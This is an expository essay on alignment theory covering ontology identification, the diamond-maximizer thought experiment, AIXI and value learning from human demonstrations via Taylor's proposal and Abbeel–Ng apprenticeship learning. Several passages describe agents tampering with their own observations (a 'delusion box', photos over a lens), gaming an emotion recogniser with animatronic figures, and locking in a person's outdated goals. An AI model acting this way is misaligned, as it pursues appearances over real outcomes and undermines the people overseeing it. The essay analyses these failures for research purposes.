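# Apprenticeship learning and models of human goals and beliefs as a way around opaque machine reasoning

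## What does it mean to locate values inside a machine's own hypotheses?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns a task from recordings of people doing it. It is usually used because showing a robot how to pour tea is easier than writing down what good pouring consists of. It has a second use in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A capable system may predict the world with internal hypotheses that nobody can read, in which case its designers cannot identify the part that represents the things people value. Learning from people is one proposed way to give such a system a goal without identifying that part. Researchers worked out the difficulty of identifying it largely by thinking about an imaginary machine that makes diamonds.

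### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

A robot that clears up a kitchen is an example of an agent, which repeatedly receives information and acts on it. The state of the kitchen is how things stand at a given moment, such as which cups are dirty and whether the tap is running. The robot receives only observations of the state, here the frames from its camera, which don't show a cup hidden behind the kettle. Its actions are commands to its motors. A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward function expresses a goal by scoring states or actions, for example by giving one point for each clean cup in the cupboard. Many papers call this kind of score a "utility function", especially when it covers whole histories.

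To plan, the robot also needs a world model, which it uses to predict what will happen in the kitchen, including the effects of its own actions (if it opens the gripper now, the cup falls). The model's ontology is the kinds of things and states it uses to describe the kitchen. If a programmer writes the model by hand, the ontology will contain cups, shelves and a variable for "dirty", and the reward function can refer to them directly. If the robot learned its model from camera footage, the model may be millions of unlabeled numbers that predict the next frame very well. Such a robot is an opaque reasoner, meaning that people can check its predictions but cannot read the hypotheses behind them. A reward of one point per clean cup therefore has no identifiable variable to refer to.

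Ontology identification means finding what a goal stated in human terms refers to inside a system's own world model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) noted that a programmer can avoid this problem by assigning utilities to states by hand, as long as the ontology is comprehensible. An ontology that the programmer designed usually is, but one that the agent learned may well not be.

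### The diamond maximizer

Cups are a slightly messy category, and human welfare is a much messier one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* therefore uses a precise goal. It asks for a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The measure of success is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. There is little room for dispute about what this goal means, so any remaining difficulty must have another source.

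The natural starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call its framework the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI's hypotheses are all computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and output predicted observations. A program $q$ that is $|q|$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI learns by eliminating the programs that its growing history of actions and observations contradicts, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes. Its world model is the weighted mixture of the remaining programs.

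AIXI then plans. In the notation of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the value at time $t$ of a history $h$, and of taking action $a$ after it, is

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

Here $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the mixture's probability that observation $o$ comes next, $w$ discounts the future, and $u$ is the utility function. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

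The utility function $u$ takes as input a history, which is a list of actions and observations. In AIXI's own case, it outputs just the reward number in the latest observation. The programs enter the formula only through $\rho$, by way of the observations they predict. The utility function never receives the contents of their working memory, so the formula has no variable for the amount of diamond.

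No general rule is known for writing a different $u$ that looks inside the programs and counts the diamonds. One program may represent the world atom by atom in a format nobody has seen. Another, in an example from Arbital, predicts the data by simulating a large universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out the next bits. To get a diamond count from that program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its thinking. Even then, it would get a count only if that thinking included both a concept of diamond and an estimate of how much diamond exists outside the simulation.

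The more recent *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to a broad class of utility functions, partly because alignment may call for goals that a user can specify. Those functions still assign utility to histories of actions and percepts.

AIXI is incomputable, and Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms derived from it remain elusive, but its problems still matter for two reasons. First, AIXI has unlimited computing power, so if the goal cannot be located inside its hypotheses, faster hardware will not help. Second, Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict internet-scale data can count as a resource-bounded approximation of AIXI, though they call the wider case for current methods neither complete nor conclusive. Only a modest resemblance matters here, which is that training for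 prediction also scores the outputs and leaves the internal format free.

### Why pictures of diamonds are not enough

AIXI can pursue any goal about its observations, but according to Arbital, if it were rewarded for seeing diamonds, it would build something that takes control of its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for seeing clean cups could tape a photograph of clean cups over its lens.

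Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made this precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Let the highest possible reward be 1, let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects without using the box, and let $P$ be its estimate of the probability that such a box exists. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent expects perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can raise $P$ as high as necessary.

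They argue the same for agents whose goal is some pattern in their observations, such as a picture of a diamond. Of the four kinds of agent they study, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box. They present these results as "arguments" rather than proofs.

Hibbard proposed a repair: score the world model and leave the raw observations out of the goal. The agent first infers the most probable model $q_0$ of its environment, then computes

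$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. A fake picture no longer earns anything by itself, because the model may represent it as a fake. Hibbard shows this on two small examples and says plainly that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The snag, for present purposes, is $u_{q_0}$. The designer has to write it before the agent has learned $q_0$, so the designer can only supply specifications (images, names, textual descriptions) for the agent to match against structures in the model later on. The specifications may match nothing, in which case, Hibbard writes, the agent fails or keeps searching. The cure for self-delusion thus depends on ontology identification.

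### Fixing the ontology in advance

If arbitrary programs are unreadable, perhaps the agent should only use hypotheses written in a format we can read. The technical tutorial *ontology identification* applies this idea to the diamond problem with an agent named AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are simulations of universes made of classical atoms, with up to $10^{100}$ particles spread over up to $10^{50}$ light-years, and all of them share one format. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. Counting diamond is then trivial, because it only requires counting the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

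In the tutorial's next scenario, the programmers know only the physics of about 1910. None of the simulations available to AIXI-atomic directly represents the real universe, which is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. The simplest hypothesis that fits the experimental results is probably a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will try to maximise diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

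Allowing other kinds of physics into the hypothesis space does not help if the counting function stays as it was. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to universes without fundamental carbon atoms, where the function finds nothing and returns a constant $c$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,E[U \mid a, \text{atomic universe}]$$

As long as $a$ does not change $p$, the first term is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. Even at $p = 0.999999$, the choice of action depends only on the remaining millionth of probability. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same failure in a system that learned its goal from labelled examples. After the system moves to a nuclear model of physics, it may find no carbon in that model, and then it is indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely.

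de Blanc's name for such an episode is an ontological crisis. His own example is an agent that must hold a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature understood as the motion of atoms, and that then acquires a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. He also tried to resolve the crisis mechanically. If $U$ scores states of the old ontology $O_0$, and $\phi$ translates states of the new ontology $O_1$ into probability distributions over states of the old one, then applying $\phi$ first and $U$ second scores the new states. A translation of this sort, from the states of a machine's model to those of a human's, is an ontology mapping. De Blanc looks for a $\phi$, and a companion map in the other direction, such that each model can stand in for the other with as little loss as possible, both in how actions change its states and in what the sensors report.

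In de Blanc's small test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior positions. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, which is what most people would expect, though de Blanc allows that one step short of the end might, at a stretch, also be a correct goal, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought. He calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and it needs both models written out as tables of transition probabilities. The result is encouraging mainly as evidence that structure and shared sensors are sometimes enough to translate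 a goal from one model to another.

### Unknown matter and unknown format

AIXI-atomic fails because its designers did not know what the world is made of, even though they could read the format of its model throughout. Arbital calls this problem the unknown substrate. It separates this from the unknown representation, where the designers know what diamond is but cannot find it in the machine's model. Ordinary AIXI has the second problem, because even complete knowledge of physics would not tell anyone where a given program represents carbon.

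The tutorial describes a programmer facing an unknown representation, which appears as ones and zeroes. The programmer might find something like a carbon concept by holding graphite, buckytubes and a diamond up to the webcam and watching which parts of the system respond. The system then revises its internal representation to save computation, and the programmer has to search again.

According to Arbital, a system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovers new physics, so this kind of trouble should come first. That seems right, and it makes the problem much less fanciful than the thought experiments suggest. Retraining the kitchen robot's vision system might disrupt its ability to identify cups, though no discovery about quarks will.

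### Why human values are harder to find than diamond

Diamond can be defined in terms of atoms. But people state their goals in high-level notions such as money or flourishing humans, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Someone who could read every atom in a machine's model would still have to say which arrangements of atoms count as flourishing humans.

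Finding something that usually accompanies the valued thing is not enough either. Soares discusses an early proposal by Hibbard, who later admitted it was flawed, to train a recogniser for positive human emotions on faces, voices and body language, and have a machine bring about as many recognised emotions as possible. The machine does best by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. In nearly all human experience, the things that look happy have been people of roughly human size who matter morally. The goal includes neither size nor moral worth, so a strong optimiser sacrifices both for a higher count. Human values have many such dimensions, and Soares adopts the view that getting a single one wrong could destroy most of what is valuable.

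Refining a concept can also force a moral decision. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, counts towards diamond. Nobody minds which answer it picks, but Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much one should care about it. A system that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities has answered that question, perhaps without anyone having raised it. The system could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would also have to locate the concept "programmer" in its model.

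### Three ways forward

One response is to constrain the hypotheses so that people can read them. Arbital suggests models built from causes and effects, in which a goal could refer to "the cause of" a picture of a diamond. Such models can be general enough to represent any computable pattern in the data, so in principle the restriction need not reduce predictive power. But the models may still be unreadable, since the best one might be a simulation of some unreadable program. The goal could also be ambiguous, because the cause of a picture could be the diamond, the light that bounced off it or the geological pressure that formed it.

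Another approach is to leave the form of the hypotheses unrestricted and learn to interpret them. Soares suggested that a system could use its own methods of inference to work out what its labelled examples were examples of, and do so again each time its model improves. He thought formalising this would require new ideas. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to make a trained system report what it knows, is part of the same effort.

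The remaining possibility is to specify the goal without reading the hypotheses at all. A commenter on Arbital's article comes close to proposing this, arguing that the problem looks like an artifact of the diamond example, which leads people to write out a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is in it. An indirect specification would define the wanted behaviour in terms of what the system perceives, and whatever process first taught the system what a "programmer" is could teach it again under new physics. This is a strong objection to hand-written goals, but hardly anyone defends those for real systems. It is less reassuring about learned goals, because a system that learns its goal from perceptions can still end up pursuing the appearance of a diamond instead of the diamond itself. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

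People are the obvious source of an indirect specification. They already have the goals and an ontology in which those goals make sense, and both affect what they do. A robot that copies how someone washes dishes needs no identifiable variable for "cup", because the person has already judged which cups are dirty. A more ambitious system would infer the reward function behind the dishwashing, or model the kitchen as the person sees it and state the goal in those terms. Jessica Taylor's proposal to learn the planning algorithms that people use takes this more ambitious approach.

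## How could learning from people make that search unnecessary?

Taylor's proposal is about what she calls a value-learning sovereign, an agent that infers what people value from their behaviour and then pursues it on its own initiative. She doesn't recommend building one, and she warns that her concrete models of it are almost certainly wrong. They are still worth studying in detail because they use separate variables for the person's picture of the world and the machine's, which makes it fairly easy to tell which ways of learning from people depend on reading the machine's hypotheses.

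### A formal ontology

In Taylor's model, the person and the AI have the same possible actions and the same possible observations. An ontology $\Omega$ consists of:

- a set $S$ of possible states
- a probability distribution over the starting state
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in a given state

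An ontology in Taylor's sense includes both the kinds of things there are and the rules by which they change, so learning somebody's ontology means learning their world model too. A utility function $U$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to a whole history $\omega$, the sequence of states the world passes through.

Her example is the vacuum-cleaner world of a standard AI textbook. The state records where the cleaner is and which squares of the floor are dirty, and the agent observes only whether its current square is clean. The goal is cleanliness over time, with later cleanliness counting for less. If $c(s)$ is the fraction of squares that are clean in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, one way to write this goal is

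$$U(\omega) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a clean floor ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as a clean floor now. The agent plans by searching for the policy $\pi$ that maximises $E[U(\omega) \mid \pi]$. So far this is the easy case from the kitchen, because a programmer wrote the states and included a variable for dirt.

### Whose ontology do the values belong to?

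Now suppose the AI has to learn $U$ from a recording of a person driving the cleaner, instead of being given it. In Taylor's sample recording, the person turns on the suction and sees a clean square, moves right onto another clean square, moves right again onto a dirty one, and cleans it. From a long enough recording, the AI should learn approximately what the person values. Taylor assumes the AI has direct access to the person's actions and observations, though a real system might first have to find the person in its own observations.

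A utility function has to score histories in some ontology, and it could be either the person's, $\Omega_H$, or the AI's own, $\Omega_{AI}$.

If it is the person's, the AI starts out knowing neither the ontology nor the utility function. It assigns a prior probability to every pair of the two. It also needs a behaviour model, an account of how goals and beliefs produce actions. Economists commonly assume that people maximise expected utility, but Taylor considers this psychologically unrealistic and wants a model in which people sometimes act suboptimally. After watching $T$ actions $a_t$ and the observations $o_t$ that followed them, the AI updates by Bayes' rule:

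$$P(\Omega_H, U_H \mid \text{recording}) \propto P(\Omega_H, U_H)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1},\, \Omega_H, U_H)$$

A pair gains probability when the person does things that someone with those beliefs and goals would be likely to do.

It would be simpler to skip $\Omega_H$ and infer only a utility function $U_{AI}$ over the ontology the AI already has. Taylor observes that existing methods work this way, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. These methods don't distinguish between the two ontologies, so in effect they assume that the person plans with the AI's model of the world.

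Taylor rejects this setup because people act on preferences about the world as they see it. This matters when a person makes a mistake that nobody with the AI's model would make. In her example, the AI knows about quantum physics, and the person gets a calculation wrong because they don't. In the kitchen, someone might put away a cup that looks clean but, according to the AI's model, is covered in bacteria.

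The AI can then conclude that the person wants bacteria in the cupboard, which means it has learned the wrong values, or it can treat the action as an error and leave the behaviour model to account for it. But these errors are correlated, since the same person will misjudge every cup that looks clean. A behaviour model that predicts the whole pattern has to include the person's idea of a clean cup. It then contains the person's ontology, so the shortcut avoids no work.

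### Three ways to plan

Suppose the AI has inferred $\Omega_H$, $U_H$ and a behaviour model. Taylor considers three ways for it to act on them.

The system could mimic the person, taking each action with the probability that the behaviour model gives it. Taylor doesn't find this very interesting by itself. She expects it to be more useful as part of other designs, such as approval-directed agents, which choose each action according to how highly an overseer would rate it. A commenter on her proposal disagreed, saying that the only reason to prefer approval direction to plain imitation is that imitating someone effectively may be harder than solving the same task in a very different way.

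The AI could also plan within the human's ontology, by looking for the policy that maximises $U_H$ as predicted by $\Omega_H$. This gives the plan that looks best by the person's own understanding of the world. The forecasts come entirely from the person's ontology, but the AI can search far better than the person can. Taylor illustrates this with Boolean satisfiability, a type of puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to make a long logical formula true. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ possible settings, so a person may have no hope of finding one that works. But the person can easily check a proposed setting by substituting it into the formula. The person's ontology therefore already predicts that the solution works, even though the person would never have found it.

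Or the AI could translate the human's utility function into its own ontology. This requires an ontology mapping $\phi$, which here translates whole histories and not single states. The AI then plans with its own predictions and the utility function

$$U_{AI}(\omega_{AI}) = E\big[U_H(\phi(\omega_{AI}))\big]$$

Taylor points to de Blanc's method as one way of looking for such a mapping. Only translation uses everything the AI knows.

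Suppose that in the vacuum world, the person believes a square stays clean once someone has cleaned it, while the AI has learned that a draught keeps blowing dust onto the square by the window. An AI that mimics the person drives the cleaner as the person would, including any detours. An AI that plans within the human's ontology finds the shortest route through the dirty squares and then stops, because in the person's model the job is done. An AI with a good translation between the person's model and its own would keep going back to the window. But its own model may describe the room in terms of airflow and particle counts, so the translation would have to specify which of those states count as "dirty".

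### Which of them require reading the machine?

Mimicry doesn't need that search because it uses the AI's model of the person only for the probabilities of actions given observations, and people can supply as much training data for those as they have patience to record. When Taylor set out the uses of value learning, she pointed out that any internal representation will do if it predicts behaviour accurately. She contrasted this with learning the values themselves, where nobody can supply the correct answers as training data without already knowing the values.

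Planning within the human's ontology is a less obvious case, because the inferred ontology and utility function may both be stored in a format as unreadable as AIXI's programs. But the AI inferred them together, so $U_H$ already applies to the states of $\Omega_H$, and nobody has to find the variable that means "dirty". The AI can use them to predict how good the person would expect the results of a given plan to be. The designers can check that prediction by describing the plan to the person and asking for their verdict, at least when the person can follow the plan.

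Taylor and a commenter had a similar disagreement. Taylor worried that a learned preference might be less trustworthy if a system used the model's internal representation of it and not just the model's predictions. The commenter replied that the system would use the representation only to predict what the person would prefer in unfamiliar cases, so the problem would be clearer if described as transfer to a new domain. Taylor agreed and said she had been confused to think the problem arose only with internal representations. If the model has learned the preference badly, its predictions should be bad too.

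Translation still requires ontology identification, because the mapping $\phi$ takes the AI's own histories as input and has to match them with things that people recognise. Comparison with human behaviour gives much less help here, because people don't act on, or talk about, the states of the machine's model. Taylor argued that the mapping would have to be very powerful and reliable, which left her quite pessimistic about the approach.

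### The exchange under the proposal

Taylor ended her sketch by doubting that any of its models would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence. The most powerful ones needed a near-complete cognitive science for the behaviour model and a very strong ontology mapping.

One commenter thought she was working on the wrong part of the problem. She seemed to be treating ontology identification as a partial solution to the "easy goal inference problem", which is to infer what people want given unlimited data and computing power. Paul Christiano writes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the difficulty is separating the good part of human decisions from the bad. The commenter could not see how anyone would do that without also dealing with ontology identification, or how solving ontology identification would help.

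The underlying disagreement was about method. Taylor and the commenter both accepted that a full solution would have to handle differences in ontology. Taylor therefore favored studying those differences now, but the commenter saw no need to work on special cases that a general solution would cover. The commenter acknowledged that each approach is sometimes right in computer science.

Taylor replied that she had tried to break goal inference into more manageable problems and wasn't sure she had found the right ones. She was continuing with ontology identification because easy versions of it could be useful elsewhere, for example in an AI that carries out concrete physical tasks, and because she saw few promising ways to work on goal inference directly.

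But after writing the proposal, she began to lean towards approaches that avoid ontology identification. The most promising one she could think of was a variation on planning within the human's ontology, in which the plan could account for the AI's different predictions without using its internal representation. She didn't specify how to do this. In the vacuum world, perhaps the AI could tell the person, in terms that fit their model, that the square by the window will look dirty again in an hour, without mentioning particle counts.

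The commenter was more pessimistic about goal inference, suspected that the problem was ill-posed, and preferred to ask how to avoid it. Every way of avoiding it that the commenter knew of defines what the system should do in terms of human behaviour, and would also avoid ontology identification. This is the main claim in favour of learning from people as a way around opacity.

The commenter argued that mimicry and planning within the human's ontology will work well only if people can develop a world model as good as the AI's. Mimicry also needs human plans as good as the AI's. If people can match the AI's world model, value learning will probably work well, at least at the level of detail Taylor was considering. They can probably match its plans too, so the commenter favoured concentrating on mimicry. Whether people can match the AI's world model depends on what the AI is for and how much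 help they have. The condition sounds severe because people usually build a capable AI to outdo them at something.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes of what "learning what I want" might mean. An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing them after the person died or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. From month to month, it might do things the person would never have thought of. A narrow learner infers the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It may correct errors, but only those the person would recognise as errors.

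Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against others', and a learner would have to extend those answers to population ethics and to technologies nobody has foreseen. He doesn't know how to do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looks more tractable, but it may give up too much, since a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use that ability.

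Christiano argues that narrow learning goes further than it seems to. People have fairly clear and very general instrumental goals, wanted as means to other things, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. An AI could learn these goals and pursue them ingeniously without settling what the resources are ultimately for. It could also help people deliberate by removing mistakes that they would recognise as mistakes, and the judgement they reach after long deliberation could then define what they value. People working with AI assistants may also be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, even though each assistant only helps with short-term goals. Christiano calls this bootstrapping, and it is directly relevant to the commenter's condition because the human in the comparison may have a good deal of machine help. He adds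 that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems isn't well understood.

In Taylor's framework, the behaviour model influences which kind of goal the AI finds. If the model assumes that people break a large goal into smaller ones, the AI will tend to detect a high-level goal, such as getting a job. If it assumes that people pursue their goal more directly, the AI will tend to detect a goal such as filling in a particular application form. Neither is a terminal goal, one that a person wants for its own sake. Taylor thinks that $U_H$ can't express terminal goals because it scores states of the person's present ontology, and people would have to clarify their concepts before they could have settled preferences about the universe as it really is.

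Because a person's narrow goals change from week to week, an AI that pursues their current goals has a reason to prevent that change. It might keep filling in application forms after the person has decided to go back to university. Taylor proposed explicitly modelling people's preference for keeping their autonomy. A commenter thought this unnecessary because people don't lock in their own current goals, so any set of preferences that correctly explains their short-term behaviour will already count against doing so. Taylor came to agree that a system that correctly learned abstract human preferences would learn this one too, but she still wanted an explanation of why a learner would be able to represent it.

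### The argument in four premises

Taylor's symbols also help sort the methods of learning from people. A learner can try to learn only behaviour (the policy), infer goals ($U_H$) with the help of a behaviour model, or infer people's world models ($\Omega_H$).

It's hard to model a person's goals in much detail without also modeling how they see the world. *The AI is the model* uses the biological term "umwelt" for the world as a particular organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. A person's may include a gym, and an AI that models the person's plans and desires needs some concept of the gym because those plans refer to it.

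At any of the three levels, the case for learning from people as a way around opacity can be set out like this:

1. Human behaviour carries enough information about what people want.
2. A system can learn to predict that behaviour without anyone reading its internal hypotheses.
3. World models as good as people's are sufficient for the task.
4. The trained system does what its predictions say.

Therefore, people can get a system to do what they want on that task without first finding the part of the system that represents their values.

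In the premise about information, "behaviour" includes what people say and correct as well as what they physically do. The amount of information needed depends on the level. A mimic needs recordings of good actions in the situations it will meet, while a system that makes new plans needs information about why those actions were good. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. He thinks it can be solved because values have a rational structure that allows an AI to infer some of them from others. For instance, someone who wants to avoid cutting their hands and learns that a cup is cracked will presumably want to throw the cup away, even if no recording shows them doing it.

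The premise about prediction rests on ordinary testing. The designers keep some recordings out of the training data and check the predictor against them. If it gives a 95% chance that the person will turn on the suction after seeing dirt, they can count how often the person did so in those recordings. The test is the same whether the predictor contains a simple model of a tidy-minded person or millions of unlabelled numbers. For untried plans, the designers compare the predicted verdict with the one people give when they hear the plan described.

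The premise about world models is the commenter's condition restated for a particular task. Clearing a kitchen presumably meets it, since people know enough about cups. So does a satisfiability puzzle, provided that the AI plans within the human's ontology and isn't restricted to mimicry, because people understand what would count as a solution. Keeping the floor clean beside a draughty window doesn't meet the condition as long as only the AI knows about the draught. Narrow value learning and bootstrapping are both ways to make more tasks meet it.

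The last premise is that the system's behavior depends only on its predictor and the program that turns the predicted probabilities into movements. In a mimic, that program draws an action from the predicted distribution and sends it to the motors. In a system that plans within the human's ontology, it searches for the plan with the highest predicted score and carries it out. For the premise to hold, the function that passed the designers' tests must keep producing the same kind of predictions after deployment, including in situations created by the system's own actions, and no separate goal picked up in training may influence its output.

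## How does apprenticeship learning turn demonstrations into a policy?

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action, though small errors can compound over a long task. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a goal, expressed as a reward function, that would explain them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good, so we can't determine what the demonstrator wanted just by assuming the policy is optimal.

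Apprenticeship learning in the narrow sense works around this by aiming only for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator. It uses an inferred reward to find that policy, but the reward doesn't have to be the right one.

### Reward as a weighted sum

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their motivating example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive and could list these considerations, but they did not believe they could put numbers on the trade-offs.

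Their method divides the work accordingly. The designer supplies $k$ features, each of which assigns every state $s$ a number between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise). The algorithm assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features,

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values and $w^*$ is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The designer also supplies the rest of the task, including the probabilities of each next state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for any reward of this form.

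Because the reward is a sum, the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ splits into the weights and a part that does not depend on them:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R^*(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w^*\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

The $k$ numbers in $\mu(\pi)$ are the policy's feature expectations. They measure how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the recordings, then looks for a policy whose feature expectations match $\mu_E$.

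### A cart in a garden

Suppose a gardener teaches a robot cart to carry tools to a shed. The designer has chosen two features, progress towards the shed and flower bed crossed, and has scaled them so that their expectations lie between 0 and 1. The gardener's trips have expectations (0.8, 0.0), which means decent progress and no damage to the flowers. Abbeel and Ng give two versions of their algorithm, and the simpler one, the projection method, goes like this:

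1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations. The cart's first policy drives straight at the shed, with expectations (1.0, 0.6). Its distance from the gardener is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.63$.
2. Use the direction from the policy to the demonstrator as reward weights. Here the direction is (-0.2, -0.6), or about (-0.32, -0.95) when scaled to length 1.
3. Find the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning. Suppose the cart can take a long path around the bed, with expectations (0.6, 0.0), and that no available policy makes less progress than that. The long path scores -0.19 and the straight line -0.89, so the long path is best.
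4. Draw a line through the old and new expectations, and find the point on it closest to the demonstrator's. In the garden this is about (0.66, 0.09), at a distance of 0.17.
5. Repeat from step 2, starting at the new point, until the distance falls below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The cart can reach the point in step 4 by mixing its two policies. At the start of each trip, it picks one at random, taking the long path with a probability of about 85% and the straight line otherwise.

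The first set of weights gives progress a negative value, as if the gardener wanted the tools to arrive late. Under those weights, even the gardener's own route scores -0.25, worse than the long path. In the next round, the weights are about (0.83, -0.55), so progress has a positive value. Both sets mostly indicate which way the cart's average behaviour has to move, and neither is an estimate of the gardener's goal in any strong sense.

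### What the guarantee covers

The weights don't need to be right, because the guarantee depends only on the distance between feature expectations. If the final policy $\tilde\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, then

$$\big|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every $w^*$ of length at most 1. (Weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 always satisfy this.) If the gardener's true weights happened to be 0.3 for progress and -0.7 for crossing the bed, the gardener would earn 0.24 and the mixture about 0.13. The gap of 0.11 is inside the promised 0.17, and the algorithm never had to learn the 0.3 or the -0.7.

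Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure stops after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds, each of which includes a full run of reinforcement learning. They also bound the number of recordings. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

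With 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the worst-case figure is about 100,000 recordings. The paper's experiments needed far fewer.

The mixed policy matches the gardener only on average. It sends the cart straight through the flowers on about one trip in seven, though the gardener never touches them. A designer who dislikes this can review the policies the algorithm found and choose one by hand, since at least one of them must perform within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator or better. In the garden, that would presumably be the policy that takes the long path.

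### The bird's nest

Now suppose a bird has nested in the grass beside the gardener's route, and the gardener steers around the nest on every trip. The recordings contain the detour, but neither feature changes when the cart rolls over the nest. A policy that avoids the nest and a policy that crushes it can therefore have identical feature expectations, and the algorithm then has no basis for choosing between them, even with a thousand more recordings.

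Abbeel and Ng cover rewards that the features capture imperfectly. If the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ plus some leftover $r(s)$, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest absolute value of $r(s)$. They describe this as a graceful degradation, which is fair when the leftover is small, but it isn't small if the gardener cares more about the nest than about a few minutes' delay.

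Adding a feature for nests would fix the problem, but someone has to think of nests first. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could express any reward. The $k$ in their bounds would then be the number of such combinations, and the required number of demonstrations would grow with it.

"Flower bed crossed" is a human concept, and a programmer has to write the code that computes it from the state of the world. The designer therefore supplies the human ontology by hand when choosing the features. If the states come from an opaque reasoner's world model, writing that code requires solving the ontology identification problem. The designer doesn't have to specify the weights but still has to find the variables.

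### Grids and highways

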